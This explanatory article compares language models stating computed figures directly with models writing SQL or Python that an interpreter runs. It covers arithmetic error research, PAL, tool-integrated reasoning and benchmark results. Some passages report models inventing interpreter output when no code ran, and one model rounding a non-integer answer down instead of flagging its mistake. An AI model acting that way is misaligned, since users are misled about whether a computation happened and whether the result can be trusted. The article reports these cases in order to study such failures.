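# Having models write queries and code instead of stating computed answers

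## Two ways a model can produce a number

A large language model is software trained on a very large body of writing to produce a likely continuation of the text it is given, such as a question. Many organisations now connect these models to their sales records, budgets or customer files so that staff can type a question in ordinary language and get a figure back.

A model can write the number itself, as it would write any other word. This is a direct answer, even if the model writes out some reasoning first, as long as no program runs. Alternatively, the model can write code or a database query, which other software runs on the data to get the answer. The code or query is a generated program, and the software that runs it, such as Python or a database engine, is the interpreter.

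A user who sees only a number often cannot tell how the model produced it, and in some current products the model chooses the method. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, its model Claude runs code for calculations with large numbers or many steps, data analysis, simulations, and any explicit instruction to compute something. Claude answers some other requests directly.

Putting questions to a database in English is an old idea. The McGovern Foundation's *April 4, 1973* recounts how geologists that year could ask a computer "What is the average concentration of aluminum in high alkali rocks?" and have it look up the analyses of the Apollo moon samples. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) traces the many systems that followed. Calculators for language models came much later. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*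 (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained models to mark the calculations in their written solutions, and a calculator overrode the model's output at each marked place.

### The model writes the number

A language model handles text in units called tokens, which are whole common words or pieces of rarer ones. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheme that keeps "beautiful" whole and splits the city name "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". The model produces one token at a time, predicting each from the tokens before it. It produces a figure such as 200 in the same way as the words around it, without a calculator unless somebody has attached one.

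Models do better at multi-step problems when they write a chain of thought, which is a series of reasoning steps in ordinary language before the answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. Van Duijn and colleagues compare this to a pupil whose teacher wants to see the working as well as the result.

Take a shop that keeps its records in two tables. A table, in the definition of PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, a page from the manual of a widely used database system, is a named collection of rows that all have the same named columns. The shop's first table is called "orders":

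| order id | customer | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 100 |
| 2 | Ana | 50 |
| 3 | Ben | 80 |

The other is called "refunds":

| order id | customer | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 20 |
| 2 | Ana | 10 |

The owner asks, "What were net sales?", meaning the value of all orders minus the money refunded to customers. The right answer is 230 - 30 = 200.

To get a direct answer, the owner (or software acting for her) pastes both tables and the question into the model's input. The model might write that the orders come to 100 + 50 + 80 = 230, that the refunds come to 20 + 10 = 30, and that net sales were therefore 200. To produce this answer, it has taken "net" to mean "after refunds", copied five amounts from five rows, and done three additions and a subtraction correctly.

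Anyone can check this by eye with five rows, but not with a shop's fifty thousand orders. The model can also only use rows that fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Even when all the rows fit, the written reasoning is weak evidence that the model used every one. If it had skipped Ben's order, it would have written 150 - 30 = 120 just as fluently, and the arithmetic would still have been correct.

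### The database computes the number

A model that writes a query may never receive the amounts. It needs the schema, a description of the database's tables, their columns and the links between them. The shop's schema would list the two tables with three columns each, and record that an order id in "refunds" refers to the order with the same id in "orders". Developers often add a little more. In *Asking but Missing* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which studies generated programs, the model gets column names, data types, a few representative values and any background knowledge that comes with the task.

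The model uses this material to write a query in SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases, which store data in tables. Androutsopoulos and colleagues explain that before relational databases arrived in the 1970s, an expert had to write a special program to get the data and had to understand how the computer stored it. An SQL query describes only the desired result, and the database engine works out how to fetch it.

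Many questions need facts from more than one table. For these, SQL has the join, which combines rows from two tables that match on a stated column. Androutsopoulos and colleagues use one table that lists each employee's department and another that lists each department's manager. Joining them on department gives a list of each employee's manager, which neither table contains alone.

For the shop, a correct query is:

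```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) - COALESCE(SUM(r.amount), 0) AS net_sales
FROM orders AS o
LEFT JOIN refunds AS r ON o.order_id = r.order_id;
```

The letters "o" and "r" are short names for the two tables. The engine begins with the lower two lines, which match each order to its refund by order id. An ordinary ("inner") join would keep only the orders that have a refund, and Ben's order would disappear. A left join keeps it. According to PostgreSQL's *Table Expressions*, the engine first performs the inner join and then adds every unmatched row of the left-hand table, with nulls, SQL's marker for a missing value, in the columns that would have come from the other table. The result is this intermediate table:

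| order id | customer | order amount | refund amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | Ana | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | Ben | 80 | null |

The engine then evaluates the top line. SUM adds up a column, giving 230 for the order amounts and 30 for the refund amounts, since it skips nulls such as Ben's missing refund. COALESCE replaces a null with a substitute value. It makes no difference on these data but is needed for a period with no refunds, because the sum of no values is null, "not zero as one might expect" according to PostgreSQL's documentation, and 230 minus null would also be null. Here the engine computes 230 - 30 and returns 200, and the model puts that figure into a sentence for the owner.

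The last line of the query matches rows on order id. A version that matched them on customer instead would also run, but would return a wrong total. Even the correct version works only if each order has at most one refund, because a left join produces one row for every match and would count the order's amount again for each further refund. The column names alone don't show whether the shop ever refunds an order in two instalments.

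### Where each design can fail

A direct answer is reliable only if three things hold:

1. The model interprets the question as the person meant it.
2. It reads every relevant row.
3. Its arithmetic is correct.

A generated program has its own list:

1. The model interprets the question as the person meant it.
2. The code is a correct translation of that interpretation.
3. The data are sound.
4. The run really happened.
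5. The model reports the result faithfully.

The model no longer reads the rows or does the arithmetic. The interpreter goes through every row the query covers, however many there are, and adds the amounts by a fixed procedure. Van Duijn and colleagues say that once an interpreter evaluates the steps, the model's only remaining task is to break the problem into executable pieces. They are describing program-aided prompting, mostly on puzzles and school problems whose wording already contains all the numbers. Their claim is too strong for a company database, where someone, usually the model, still has to decide what the question means in terms of the particular tables.

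Interpretation appears on both lists, and running code does not improve it. Hu and colleagues give the example "Which districts had the most withdrawals?", which could refer to the number of withdrawals or the total amount withdrawn. A model may choose one reading without asking. They call this an execution decision, meaning a choice in the implementation whose alternatives would give different outputs on at least one dataset that fits the schema. The definition is useful because it also covers choices that don't look like ambiguities of language, such as who counts as an account holder, or whether a summary row in a table is an entity in its own right. The shop faces many such choices, including whether "net" also excludes sales tax and whether a January refund on a December order reduces December's sales or January's. If the system returns only a figure, the owner cannot see how the model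 made these choices, and 230 looks as plausible as 200. A query shows the choices to someone who can read SQL.

A model can also understand the question and still write the wrong code. Small differences in SQL can change the result. PostgreSQL's documentation shows a left join between two three-row tables, with an extra restriction on the right-hand table. The query returns three rows if the restriction is in the join condition, but one if it is in the WHERE clause, which filters rows after the join. Both queries are valid, and neither produces an error.

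Bad data can make both a direct answer and a query's result wrong, but the problem is easier to miss with a query. Suppose a clerk has entered Ben's order twice, so the query now returns 280. A model working from the pasted rows would have the duplicate in its input and might point it out. A model that wrote its query from the schema would not have seen the rows.

The run must really have happened, because a language model can produce text that looks like a query and its output with no database involved. By the definitions above, the resulting figure is a direct answer, with all the risks of one. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) separates three conditions for this reason: the model reasons in words, the model simulates running code, or an interpreter executes the code. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct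 algorithm but makes mistakes when it tries to follow the algorithm itself, typically by losing track of values as they change. They add that people are no better at this, since most of us can explain long division but may still make a mistake when dividing 12345 by 42.

When a model actually runs code, readers can inspect the code and the interpreter's output as well as the model's prose. The model also gets error messages it can use. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the documentation for a tool that lets models write and run Python in an isolated environment, notes that a model can keep rewriting and rerunning failed code until it runs. This process catches a misspelt column name but not a join on the wrong column, which can run without an error.

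Finally, the sentence the owner reads must report the result correctly. The interpreter returns only the number 200, and the model generates the words around it token by token, as it does everything else it writes. It can copy the figure wrongly, attach the wrong currency, or describe the total for every order in the table as last month's sales. Ruling out these errors requires comparing the sentence with both the interpreter's output and the query that produced it.

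## Errors when the model states the number itself

Researchers can test a model's arithmetic separately from its understanding of a question or table by giving it two numbers and asking only for their sum or product. The strongest models of late 2026 pass nearly all such tests if they reason at length first. Many models still make mistakes when they have to answer immediately, and their wrong answers are often close enough to the right ones to go unnoticed.

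### How a model adds

People who add on paper start with the units column and carry to the left. A model writes its answer from left to right, so it must write the first digit before the later ones, even though a carry from those later columns can change it. For example, 4,617 + 5,382 is 9,999, but 4,617 + 5,383 is 10,000, so raising the last digit of one number by one changes every digit of the answer.

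The way models split numbers into tokens adds a complication. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of addition errors, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 group digits in threes from the left, with any one or two leftover digits at the end. They split 12345678 into 123, 456 and 78, where a person would write 12,345,678. Google's Gemini 2.5 models appear to treat each digit as its own token.

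Interpretability researchers, who examine the values inside a model as it runs, have found that models add differently from the school method. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues further trained GPT-2-XL, an older model, to add numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of new sums right. Each answer in this range fits in one token, so the model has to produce all of it in one step. The researchers read off a provisional answer after each of the model's 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was seldom exactly right but often within 10 of the correct one, and later layers settled the exact digits.

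The model adds numbers using two kinds of internal signal. One kind favours all numbers of about the right size. The other kind is periodic and favours every second, fifth or tenth number. For 15 + 93, the size signal favours numbers near 108, the signal with period 2 favours even numbers, and the signal with period 10 favours numbers ending in 8. Together they pick out 108 even if the size signal is a little off, because the nearest other numbers ending in 8 are 98 and 118.

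Each periodic signal performs its own small addition. The interpretability company Goodfire gives the example of 6 + 8 in *a geometric calculator*. On a circle with five positions, 6 sits at position 1 and 8 at position 3, so their sum belongs at position 4, which is where 14 sits. The model simultaneously does this on circles of two and ten positions. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found numbers arranged along a helix in three mid-sized models and proposed that the models add by manipulating the helices of the two inputs.

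Longer sums need carries between tokens. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes one digit per token, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Before it writes each digit, the model has to estimate how much the columns to the right will contribute. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5. The tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11, which together are worth 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. The carry is the whole part of 1.51, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6.

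The researchers found that the model's internal state tracks this quantity as a continuous value. They treated its estimate as the true value plus random noise with standard deviation σ, which gives the probability of a wrong carry as:

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

δ is the fractional part of the true value, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The best fit to the model's off-by-one errors gave a σ of about 0.05. With that σ, an error is practically impossible when the true value is 1.51. The probability rises to about 2% at 1.90 and about 34% at 1.98, because a little noise can push the estimate past 2. The fit was good but not perfect, with an R² of 0.80.

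Another of their experiments also pointed to carries as the main weakness. They corrected the model's digits using two values read from its internal state, the column sum and the carry, and got 86.7% of digits right. Replacing the model's estimate of the carry with the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while replacing only the column sum with its true value raised it to 90.5%.

### Where long sums go wrong

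Bie and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked each model, "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They marked leniently, ignoring commas and accepting any reply that contained the right total. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits.

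Two kinds of mistake explain most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right. The correct total of 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left gets 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by a shift of up to ten places.

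A close-carry error happens next to a column that adds up to exactly 9, just too low for a carry, or exactly 10, just high enough for one. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes a number in the thirties. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units add up to 10, and a model that misses the carry writes a number in the twenties. The noise described by Wen and colleagues would also cause the most errors in these columns, because a sum of 9 or 10 puts the estimate near a whole number.

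The table gives the two types' combined share of each model's wrong answers. It does not show how often a model was wrong.

| Model | Digits per token | Share of wrong answers that were misalignment or close-carry errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

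Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's came from misaligning the numbers. Some models also gave answers that were far too long, occasionally thousands of digits.

Misalignment seems to come partly from how models split numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, the length of a full token, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which use single-digit tokens, most often shifted it by one. GPT-5 was also significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. But single-digit tokens don't prevent these errors, since the models that use them made more misalignment errors overall.

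Close-carry errors seem more independent of one another. If a model errs on each close carry with probability p, regardless of what happened at the others, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01 and 20 close carries, that is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Roughly a fifth of the columns in random numbers produce a close carry, so 20 is typical for a sum of two 100-digit numbers. A sum of two ten-digit numbers has about two, and the same model would get it right 98% of the time. A model can therefore make no errors in a few trials on short numbers and still fail regularly on long ones.

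To test the formula, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries and set p to match each model's error rate on them. They counted how many close carries each model got right before its first mistake. Gemma 3 27B followed the predicted pattern closely. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, the one nearest the units digit, so the formula is only approximate for them.

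### What written reasoning adds

A chain of thought removes much of the difficulty. The model can write out its working starting from the units column, as people do, and write down each carry before using it.

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, measured the effect in tests that date from October 2025. They gave eight models 500 problems of each type, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits, and forbade calculators and code. An answer counted as exact only if it was right to 15 significant digits. GPT-5's results at its lowest and highest reasoning settings were:

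| Task | Exact, minimal reasoning | Exact, maximal reasoning | Average tokens, maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| Mean of 2 to 5 numbers | 33.2% | 73.8% | 3,613 |
| Powers and roots | 2.4% | 46.8% | 28,086 |
| Standard deviation of 2 to 5 numbers | 3.8% | 34.4% | 19,709 |

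At the minimal setting, GPT-5 used about 21 tokens per problem, little more than the answer. The gain in multiplication therefore took more than 8,000 extra tokens per product. Kreitner and colleagues could not see whether the commercial models had used a tool despite the instructions, so they treat these scores as upper bounds.

The figure of 34.4% for standard deviations understates how useful the answers are, because few people need 15 correct digits. The researchers also recorded roughly what fraction of the digits was right before the first error, and GPT-5 averaged 74.4% at maximal reasoning. Once the exact answers are excluded, that average implies that its wrong standard deviations matched the true values to about nine digits on average, which is enough for almost any business report. For multiplication at minimal reasoning, the same calculation gives only about three correct digits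 in a wrong answer, which is too few for an invoice.

Other models gained less from reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of exact multiplications rose from 20.6% to 42.2%, although it used nearly 12,000 tokens per problem. With or without reasoning, every model scored above 95% on sorting up to five numbers and on picking the largest or smallest.

### What current models can do unaided

Answers without written reasoning have improved since then, but unevenly. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, asked thirteen models for immediate answers to 1,000 problems of each type, after showing them ten solved examples. The study is mainly about whether meaningless filler tokens placed before the answer improve accuracy. Before the researchers added any filler, the scores included these:

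| Model | Product of two four-digit numbers | Five to seven nested operations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 23.2% |

Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading the scores as a ranking, partly because they could not control how each provider ran its model. GPT-5.5's 98.5% is also not directly comparable with GPT-5's 14.2%, because four-digit numbers are much easier than most of those in the tests by Kreitner and colleagues. The rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 is more informative because both models answered the same problems. The result for Qwen3.5-397B is also more informative. It was almost perfect at single products but failed four times out of five when it had to chain several small operations without writing anything down.

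With reasoning, the leading models solve almost all the problems in the usual tests. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten models 220 problems, with no tools and a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The problems were sums of two numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of two numbers with 2 to 20 digits. At high reasoning settings, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and made errors only on sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits.

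Five large models with downloadable weights solved between 149 and 199 of the problems. They too were dependable at moderate lengths, making a combined two errors in 600 attempts on sums of up to 30 digits and products of up to ten-digit numbers. Most of them failed on longer problems, often because they ran out of tokens.

The leading models can therefore add or multiply two numbers of any length found in ordinary accounts if they reason first. They can also compare and sort short lists. Without reasoning, only some current models can reliably multiply four-digit numbers. Evidence on division, powers, roots and standard deviations is older and less favourable, and Mohsenvand did not test the 2026 models on them. None of these tests involves a long column of figures. A shop's annual total requires thousands of additions, and the model must also read every row correctly.

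Each leading model got all 180 of the products and shorter sums right, but that result is still statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.7%. Mohsenvand also proved that when each step of a calculation can use the text of earlier steps, as in a chain of thought, no finite set of tests can establish that a model is right at every length.

Mohsenvand avoided this problem by restricting what the model sees. The system, also called Sketchpad, uses a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with extra training. The model reads three cells of a worksheet at a time and writes the result of one small step, while ordinary software moves it around the sheet. Only 2,446 different views can occur, so Mohsenvand could check them all, and the system solved all 220 problems. Without the worksheet or the extra training, the same model solved 23. It solved only 3 when it also wrote a chain of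 thought, because it kept running out of tokens.

### Why wrong numbers look plausible

When models multiply incorrectly, their answers are often close to the correct ones. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five models 16,991 multiplication problems, the largest a three-digit number times a four-digit one, and allowed no written reasoning. The models are small, with roughly 0.8 to 3 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). Qwen3.5-397B has about 200 times as many as Qwen3.5-2B, one of the five, so the error patterns may not carry over to leading models.

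Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the products right. Its wrong answers differed from the true ones by only 1.1% on average. For 99 × 55 = 5,445, an error of that size would give about 5,385, which a reader could easily miss at a glance.

Bolton and colleagues connect this to the separate signals for size and exact digits that Zhou and colleagues found. If the size signal works but the digit signals fail, the model writes a number of about the right size with some wrong digits. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, against 44.4% expected by chance. In the highest columns, most errors were off by one. The parity pattern was weaker in two related Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models. The carry-noise formula of Wen and colleagues did not fit the multiplication errors at all, so the near misses in addition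 and multiplication may have different causes.

A rough estimate would catch many misalignment errors, such as answering 5,679,006 for 555,555 + 123,456 (the correct sum is 679,011), but it would miss a close-carry error. The hundreds column in this sum adds up to exactly 10 once it includes the carry from the tens, and a model that misses the resulting carry writes 678,011. That total is wrong by 1,000, or 0.15%, and its last three digits are correct, so someone who checks only the rough size and those digits would accept it.

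A reader cannot tell from the reply that the number is wrong. In Mohsenvand's tests, the wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete and well within the token limit, and GPT-6.1 Sol's had the same form as its correct ones. The model's internal state may contain some evidence of an error. Wen and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6% by checking each digit against the column sum and carry in that state. A person who sees only the final number cannot make that check and has to redo the sum.

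## Handing the arithmetic to an interpreter

Python multiplies long numbers correctly every time, so an obvious remedy for a model's arithmetic errors is to have the model write the calculation as code and let Python run it. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan et al., 2022) showed that this helps on school mathematics problems. Later systems let models run code repeatedly while they reason.

### Program-aided prompting

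PAL stands for "program-aided language models". It relies on few-shot prompting, in which the researcher places a few solved examples before the new question and the model continues in the same style. In a chain-of-thought prompt, each example contains a question, some reasoning in words and a final answer. In a PAL prompt, each example contains a question and a short program. One question is about a woman with $23 who buys five bagels at $3 each. A program in PAL's style would be:

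```python
money_at_start = 23
bagels = 5
price_per_bagel = 3
money_spent = bagels * price_per_bagel
answer = money_at_start - money_spent
```

The example stops there, without giving the answer of 8. When the model gets a new question, it writes a similar program. The interpreter runs the program once, and the output is the final answer, which is never passed back to the model.

Shortly after Gao and colleagues posted their work on PAL, Chen, Ma, Wang and Cohen posted a very similar method called Program of Thoughts. Gao and colleagues point out two differences. Chen's team tested only mathematical problems, while Gao's team also tested tasks such as counting objects and tracking their positions. Chen's team also chose prompt examples for each benchmark, while Gao's team took examples from earlier chain-of-thought studies where they existed and rewrote them as code, which makes it easier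 to attribute a difference in scores to the method.

Gao and colleagues mostly used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code that is now long obsolete. They tested it on GSM8K, the school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had published, and on a version with large numbers called GSM-Hard:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
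| PAL | 72.0% | 61.2% |

The PAL researchers created GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Reworking all 1,319 answers by hand would have taken too much work, so they took PAL programs that had correctly answered the original problems, changed the number and ran them again. They worked out only the remaining 50 answers by hand. This procedure favours PAL wherever a program had reached the right original answer by a wrong method. The researchers checked 25 programs and found no such case. That result is compatible with a rate of up to about 11%, which is too low to explain PAL's 38-point lead. Some of the new problems make no sense, such as one about a bumper car rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red.

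### Why PAL scored higher

The improvement depended on the interpreter. When Gao and colleagues had the model write the program and then work out the result itself instead of running the code, its GSM8K score fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, barely above its score with no written reasoning.

They also checked whether large numbers cause errors in the model's reasoning or only in its arithmetic. They compared 25 randomly chosen chains of thought for GSM-Hard problems with those for the original versions. In 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, and in the rest it was a close paraphrase. In one chain, the model correctly reasoned that a 5% discount leaves 95% of the price, but then gave 95% of $3,921,772.07 as $3,730,654.07. The right figure is $3,725,683.47, so the answer was about $5,000, or 0.13%, too high.

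On the ordinary GSM8K problems, arithmetic explains less of the gain, because half the numbers are between 0 and 8. Other researchers had attached a calculator to Codex's chain of thought, which raised its score by only 2.3 points, while PAL raised it by 6.4. Writing a program therefore seems to also help the model set out the solution.

PAL's accuracy depends partly on meaningful variable names. When Gao and colleagues replaced them with single letters, PAL's score fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below chain of thought's 63.1% in the same test. Adding comments to explain the letters raised the score to 69.0%. Python ignores comments and treats all names alike, so the difference must come from how the text helps the model write the rest of the program.

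PAL also requires a model that can code. With text-davinci-001, an early general-purpose model, PAL scored 8.6% and chain of thought scored 26.5%. With the model's successor, text-davinci-002, PAL scored 65.8% and chain of thought scored 46.9%.

PAL still failed on 28% of the GSM8K problems. Because Python does the arithmetic correctly, nearly all of these failures must come from misread questions or wrong programs. PAL's advantage over chain of thought also shrank when the researchers sampled 40 solutions per problem and took the most common answer. PAL then scored 80.4% and chain of thought 78.0%.

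### Alternating text and code

A PAL program runs only after the model has finished writing, so the model cannot react if the program crashes or returns an absurd result. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model writes some reasoning and some code, receives the interpreter's output and continues from there. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, describe one round as:

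c = f(q, h)

r = I(c)

new h = h + c + r

Here q is the question, h is everything in the solution so far, f is the model, c is the code it writes, I is the interpreter and r is the result. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of runs.

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to work this way. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the choices it made in successful attempts more likely. Bai and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of the quality of the code or reasoning. They excluded the interpreter's output from the training calculation because the model had not written it. They raised the limit on code runs from two to four during training. By the end, the model was writing code for nearly every problem.

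Code can replace a lot of written reasoning. The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 34.4% on three sets of competition problems and used 1,726 tokens per answer. A model of the same size that reasoned only in words averaged 44.7% but used 13,831 tokens per answer.

In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) compared stronger and weaker models that use code. The stronger models more often checked intermediate results, revised failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal. Both groups broke problems into smaller parts.

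### The theoretical case for a code tool

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue formally that a code tool extends what a model can solve. For a question x, they consider every full solution y that a model p writes with at least some minimum probability ε:

supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

Their theorem states that, for some ε and some problems, the solution set of a model with a tool contains every solution in the text-only model's set and at least one more.

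Lin and Xu observe that the tool model can write anything the text-only model can, because it can always choose not to use the tool. To show what the tool adds, they imagine a function whose output, a string of m bits, is unpredictable to anyone who has not run it. The tool model runs the function, while the text-only model has to guess. If the two models are otherwise identical, the text-only model is 2^m times less likely to write the same solution. For m = 256, that factor is about 10^77.

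The guessing argument works, but the argument that nothing is lost has a gap. It shows only that the tool model writes each text-only solution with a probability above zero, while the theorem requires at least ε. Suppose a text-only model writes a solution 10% of the time, and a tool model uses code in half its attempts and so writes that solution only 5% of the time. If ε is 8%, the solution belongs to the text-only model's set but not to the tool model's, so a tool can displace some solutions while adding others.

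The unpredictable function is also an idealisation. Lin and Xu give SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, as a practical counterpart, but a model could in principle work through SHA-256 in writing. The obstacle is the length of the written work, which Lin and Xu address in a separate argument. A Python loop takes about a few dozen tokens to write, whether it runs over ten million numbers or a billion. A model that carries out the loop in words has to write something for every number. So for any token limit, there is a problem size beyond which only the model with the tool can carry out the procedure.

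This argument counts only tokens towards the limit, so it assumes that the program finishes in a reasonable time. It also assumes that the model has to carry out the procedure, when there may be another way to solve the problem. A text-only model cannot add up the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 one by one, but it can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. No such formula gives the total of a shop's fifty thousand orders, so the argument applies fully to questions like that.

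To test the theory, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use Python, gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems, and compared it with the original text-only model. On 15.4% of the problems, only the model with Python found a solution, and on 1.8%, only the text-only model did. The model with Python still led by about 9% on the problems that depended least on computation, as rated by Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the text-only model hadn't received the extra training, so the comparison combines the effects of the tool and the training.

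Bai and colleagues separated the effect of code from the effect of training by testing a model before and after training, each time with and without code. Given enough attempts, the untrained model with code solved the most problems, so code lets a model solve more problems even without the training. Both studies measure whether a model can solve a problem at least once in many attempts, but a user normally sees only one attempt.

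### Scores with and without code

An interpreter nearly eliminates errors on plain calculations. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) used 300 expressions involving addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers, with answers to three decimal places. Six small and medium-sized models averaged about 86% accuracy without tools and 99.8% with a working interpreter.

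The gains are less uniform on problems that also require a plan. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, assembled PyMath, a set of competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, used several sets, including a collection of hard competition problems called BeyondAIME. The table gives some of the scores from both studies:

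| Model | Problems | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | PyMath | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| o4-mini | PyMath | 45.1% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | PyMath | 28.0% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PyMath | 30.0% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | BeyondAIME | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| TRICE-30B | BeyondAIME | 71.0% | 82.5% |

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the PyMath comparison, though newer models have since replaced it. It gained 4.4 points, much less than o4-mini's 19.3, perhaps because it already solved more of the problems without help.

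TRICE-30B is a version of Qwen3-30B-Thinking that Cheng and colleagues trained to use code. Before this training, the model did worse with access to Python than without it, even though it hardly ever ran any code. Merely having the tool available apparently disrupted its reasoning.

Training a model to use tools can also make it worse at working without them. When Cheng and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3 model only on examples that used code, its text-only score on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its answers hit the length limit. In one of those answers, the model wrote a Python program with no interpreter available, invented the output and reasoned from it. It then repeated almost the same line of code more than 1,500 times until it ran out of tokens. Mixing text-only examples into the training data raised the score to 49.0%. Bai and colleagues likewise found a significant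 drop when they removed the interpreter from a model trained to use one.

When a product disables code execution or its interpreter is down, a model that learned to use code may therefore give worse answers than one that never did.

### What models use code for

Models use code for more than arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label the main purpose of the code TRICE-30B used in each problem it solved. That purpose was more often exploration (such as working out small cases to find a pattern) or a search through many possibilities than precise calculation.

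One problem is to count the different necklaces that can be made from 16 red and blue beads with no three beads in a row of the same colour. Two necklaces count as the same if rotating or flipping one gives the other. Burnside's lemma, a standard counting rule, gives the answer as the average number of arrangements that each of the 32 rotations and flips leaves unchanged.

TRICE-30B planned this in words and used code to do the counting. It found a total of 2,272 for the rotations and 544 for the flips, which gives (2,272 + 544)/32 = 88. It then checked the answer by listing all 2,206 valid arrangements and grouping the equivalent ones, which again gave 88. A person could follow the same plan but would be unlikely to list 2,206 arrangements by hand as a check.

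A model can also choose the wrong kind of code for a problem. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) distinguishes calculator-style code, which evaluates an expression the model has already worked out, from algorithmic code, which carries out the solution itself. It attributes many failures to this choice rather than to poor reasoning.

### Correct code for the wrong plan

Before its tool training, Qwen3-30B-Thinking got the necklace problem wrong. It did the counting in words, made a mistake and arrived at 2,420/32 = 75.625. The number of necklaces must be whole, so this result should have revealed the mistake. The model then wrote a program that contained the same faulty assumptions and rounded the result down to 75, which the model gave as its answer. This is a silent error, because the program returned a wrong result without any error message.

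Such cases are common. Bai and colleagues analysed 960 answers that their trained model gave to 60 competition problems. In 36.0% of the 615 wrong answers, all the code ran without an error. In 39.4% of the 345 correct answers, at least one piece of code failed. By these figures, 51% of the answers whose code all ran were wrong, compared with 74% of the answers with a failure. A clean run is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is right.

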